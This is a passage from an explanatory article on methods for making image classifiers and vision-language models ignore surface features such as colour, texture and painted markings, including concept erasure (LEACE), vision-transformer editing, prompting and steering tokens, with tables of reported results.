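| Water birds or land birds | Background | 75.3% | 93.2% |
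| Blond hair or not | The person's sex | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| Cats or dogs | Background | 62.1% | 78.3% |

These are large gains for such a small change, and they match or beat several methods that require retraining. But the best value of r varied greatly between tasks, from 13 per cent for the birds to 65 per cent for hair. When r was too high, a different combination became the least accurate, and still higher values damaged the whole network. The rule for choosing r compares accuracy between combinations, so using it probably requires at least a few pictures labelled with both the class and the unwanted feature.

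The method also depends on finding a connection that carries little besides the unwanted feature. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd digits from even ones, then tried to make it forget individual digits. This worked for every digit except 3, which they think has no features of its own because it shares them with 8. The same problem could arise with paint. If a network uses one feature for stripes on zebras, tigers and vans, changing its weight for "van" is fairly safe, but changing its weight for "zebra" removes evidence that helps identify zebras. Each edit affects only one class's score, so a striped van might still get a high score for "zebra" after the "van" weight is changed.

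### Erasing a surface from the features

Another approach removes information about a surface from a network's features before they reach the final classifier. Removing a chosen property from features is called *concept erasure*. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for preventing linear classifiers from using the property. A linear classifier, such as the last layer of most image classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

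The method relies on a theorem about averages. Suppose we want to remove the difference between striped and plain objects. No linear classifier can predict stripes better than a constant guess if and only if the two groups have the same average features. When they do, any weighted sum of the features also has the same average for both groups. "Better" here means a lower average loss, and the theorem holds for every convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, including the usual cross-entropy.

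*LEACE* replaces the features x with

x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the features. W here is not a layer's weights but a transformation that rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part that is correlated with stripes, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part. Of all the linear changes that make the averages equal, this one alters the features least. The published tests used language models, where it removed information about gender and parts of speech.

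Making the averages equal does not remove all information about a pattern. Suppose that, after erasure, a feature is −1 or +1 for plain objects and −3 or +3 for striped ones. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the feature, but a classifier that squares it can separate them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two features. Erasing stripes in an early layer therefore does not guarantee that the model will ignore them, because the later layers are not linear. Even in the last layer, erasure only equalises averages, so repainting one particular van could still change its label.

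Erasure also causes problems when the surface and the label are linked, as when most vans are white. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear erasure then requires a trade-off. The same conflict arises when a training penalty demands equal overall rates. If the features carry no linear information about colour within either class, white and coloured vehicles can have the same average score only if vans and cars do too, in which case the score no longer distinguishes vans from cars. A network that still distinguishes them after ordinary erasure must therefore carry some linear information about colour within at least one class.

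He and colleagues tested this with four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. After *LEACE*, all four models' features still contained information about the erased attribute among people with the same label. They propose a version of *LEACE* that makes the averages equal within each label instead. They tried it on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube. Their version recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost to ordinary erasure, without meaningfully increasing the remaining information about the tube.

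The version that works within labels would probably be better for ignoring paint, for the same reason that penalties within classes worked better during training. But both versions change the features for every class at once, so erasing stripes to help recognise vans would also remove evidence for zebras, unless the designer kept a copy of the original features for the classes that need them.

### Edits of vision transformers

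Santurkar and colleagues edited convolutional networks, and *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) presented the first method for editing trained vision transformers. It lists three requirements for a good edit: correct the model's prediction for the chosen picture, extend the correction to similar pictures, and leave predictions for unrelated pictures unchanged.

A newer method, *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), meets the first and last requirements much better. It corrects a network's errors on medical images while protecting 500 images that the network already classifies correctly. The method records the features that reach the edited layer from these images, and restricts the weight change to directions in which those features have almost no strength. The change therefore hardly affects the layer's output for the protected images. The table compares X-Edit with the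 2024 method.

| Images | X-Edit: errors fixed | X-Edit: test accuracy | 2024 method: errors fixed | 2024 method: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 92 of 93 | −1.0 points | 77 of 93 | −28.4 points |
| Retina | 38 of 38 | −0.5 | 27 of 38 | −9.3 |
| Liver, task 1 | 11 of 11 | −5.7 | 6 of 11 | −33.3 |
| Liver, task 2 | 8 of 8 | −4.3 | 1 of 8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning fixed all eight errors in the second liver task, but test accuracy fell by 56.7 points. X-Edit also lost some accuracy on new pictures, because it protects only features like those in the chosen 500. The "errors fixed" column counts errors in the pictures used for the edit, so a network corrected in this way on one photograph of a checked van might still fail on another.

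*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces which of a network's internal features contribute to a label and switches off the misleading ones. In tests on seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, this reduced the network's reliance on those cues and had little effect on overall accuracy. One cue was graffiti, which is common on railway freight cars and which a vision transformer trained on ImageNet had learned to use as evidence for the label "freight car". Graffiti is a pattern on the object itself, so this is one of the few edits that deals with an object's own surface. It stops graffiti from counting in favour of "freight car", but doesn't show that the network would recognise a van covered in graffiti.

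Switching off parts of a network doesn't always make it ignore a feature. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a transformer that classified chest X-rays, some of which had text in a corner. An attention head is a unit that determines which image patches to combine, and one head focused on this text in 62 per cent of the X-rays. Removing all three heads that behaved this way made no detectable difference to the network's output. The study concludes that information about the text was spread too widely through the network to remove. The result could also mean that the network registered the text but hardly used it.

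Edits can have side effects that ordinary test pictures do not reveal. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) compared several editing methods and found that editing generally made networks less robust to pictures that differed from their training data. Edits to different layers could give similar accuracy but different robustness. After editing a classifier to ignore checks, a designer should also test it on tartan, snow and other conditions that the edit was not meant to affect.

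### Asking for shape

A vision-language model takes instructions, so a user without access to its weights can try asking it to ignore the surface. The instruction can include exceptions, such as "ignore colour and markings unless the animal is a cat".

Gavrikov and colleagues used cue-conflict pictures to compare a neutral question with instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." In one example, changing only the wording of the instruction varied the shape bias from 49 to 72 per cent, with little change in how often the answer matched either the shape or the texture. Asking for texture had a larger effect than asking for shape, which often gave about the same result as the neutral question.

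Poor wording doesn't seem to explain the limit. The researchers had a language model repeatedly write new instructions, using the scores as feedback. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best shape and texture instructions produced scores 23.3 points apart. The search found stronger texture instructions than people had written, but no stronger shape instructions. Because it used the test pictures, the instructions might work less well on new pictures.

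A model with a shape bias of 72 per cent still classifies by texture in more than a quarter of the pictures where it recognises either cue. In the original experiment, people told to ignore shape lowered their shape bias from 96 to about 70 per cent. Both people and models therefore seem to have trouble completely ignoring the cue they usually use.

Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the models' confidence in their answers. The part of a vision-language model that processes the picture passed on information about both shape and texture, but the language part usually put nearly all its confidence in one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers for only 17.7 per cent of pictures, so the model had mostly discarded the other cue by the time it answered. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

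### Showing examples

A user can also show a model a few labelled pictures along with the question, a method called *in-context learning*. The examples can affect the model's answer without changing its weights. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* to repeat the kind of experiment that psychologists do with children and invented words.

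The test images were photographs of ten simple solids, such as cubes and cones, in four colours. In one task, a model was shown a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. The yellow cube matches the dax in shape and the fep in colour, so the answer shows which of the two the model relies on. In another task, the model was shown three objects with the same name, shape and colour, and had to say whether the name also applied to an object that matched them only in shape or only in colour. In the third task, it had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects.

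On average, versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude all gave moderately more weight to shape than to colour. The difference was usually larger with photographs than with written descriptions such as "a red cube". In descriptions, the models also gave more weight to whichever property came first. Mentioning shape first, or leaving colour out, would therefore probably help a model ignore colour.

Showing a model a few examples in different colours is a much less reliable way to teach it to ignore colour than logic suggests. If a red cube, a blue cube and a green cube are all called "dax", colour can't define the word. In a test of one model, Gemini 1.5, varying the colours did seem to make it rely more on shape, but the results were noisy and inconsistent. When both colour and shape varied, the model became surprisingly unlikely to apply the name to new objects. The objects had plain colours, so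 the study does not cover texture or pattern.

### Cues that instructions do not reach

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov et al., 2026) also compared instructions, examples and a new method on its seven kinds of conflict, such as a pictured object against a written word, or coarse structure against fine detail. In the colour test, the red, green and blue values each came from a different photograph.

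A program searched for the best instruction for each cue. The search used different object classes from the final test, which avoids a weakness of the 2024 study. For in-context learning, the prompt included five examples in which the correct answer always matched the chosen cue.

The new method uses *steering tokens*. Tokens are the lists of numbers that a vision transformer makes from a picture's patches. The researchers added 32 further tokens that do not come from the picture, and trained only those, leaving all the model's weights unchanged. The extra tokens affect how the model processes the patches, and then pass into its language part along with them. Training minimised

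−log(probability of the chosen object) − λ × log(total probability of all the objects in the picture)

The second term, usually with λ = 5, discourages the model from naming something that isn't there. Each cue needed its own set of tokens.

The table gives results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each figure is the share of answers that followed the chosen cue, excluding answers that named none of the objects.

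| Chosen cue | Neutral question | Best instruction | Five examples | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured object, not the written word | 88.0% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Written word, not the pictured object | 12.0% | 98.5% | 2.5% | 97.7% |
| Object in front | 52.9% | 68.4% | 53.2% | 99.3% |
| Coarse structure | 55.8% | 63.1% | 48.4% | 99.3% |
| Fine detail | 44.2% | 58.2% | 52.1% | 87.4% |
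| Green values | 47.1% | 48.8% | 46.8% | 86.2% |
| Red values | 32.6% | 33.0% | 32.5% | 44.7% |

Instructions worked very well for choosing between an object and a word, but had less effect on coarse structure and fine detail, and almost none on red and green values. Steering tokens controlled most of the cues that instructions could not. Larger Qwen3.5 models followed instructions better on average, whereas the 2024 study found no sign that larger language models helped.

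Examples were nearly useless, because the model gave almost the same answers whether they favoured the pictured object or the written word. They seemed to work only when they favoured the pictured object. When the researchers asked models to explain the pattern in the examples that favoured the written word, 74 to 100 per cent of the explanations identified the written word as the rule, but the models followed that rule in only 3 to 35 per cent of their answers.

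To find out why some instructions failed, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read each cue from the models' internal features. The classifiers identified objects and words, or the left and right halves of a picture, with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy at the best layer, but reached at most 72 per cent for coarse structure and fine detail, and 49 per cent for the three colour values. An instruction can only direct a model to information that its language part can use. Steering tokens act earlier, while the model is still processing the picture, so they can change what information reaches the language part.

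Steering tokens can cause new errors too. With λ = 5, InternVL3.5-8B followed the chosen colour in 90 to 93 per cent of the answers that named an object in the picture, but 12 to 28 per cent of all its answers named something that wasn't in it. Raising λ reduced these errors to about 5 or 6 per cent, but also removed most of the control over red and blue.

The study did not test texture against shape, and a photograph hidden in the red values of a picture is very different from a red van. A model that can't pick out the hidden photograph might still follow an instruction to ignore a van's colour. The test with written words is the closest to repainting, since sign-writing also puts words on objects. With a good instruction, all four models in that test chose the pictured object in at least 96.5 per cent of the answers that named either the object or the word.

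For other kinds of paint, a designer with access to the model's weights could train steering tokens on pictures of repainted objects. As with any training on altered pictures, it is unclear how far the result would extend to surfaces that the pictures did not include. The tokens' advantage over a permanent edit is that a user can add them when sorting vehicles and leave them out when sorting cats, whose markings matter.
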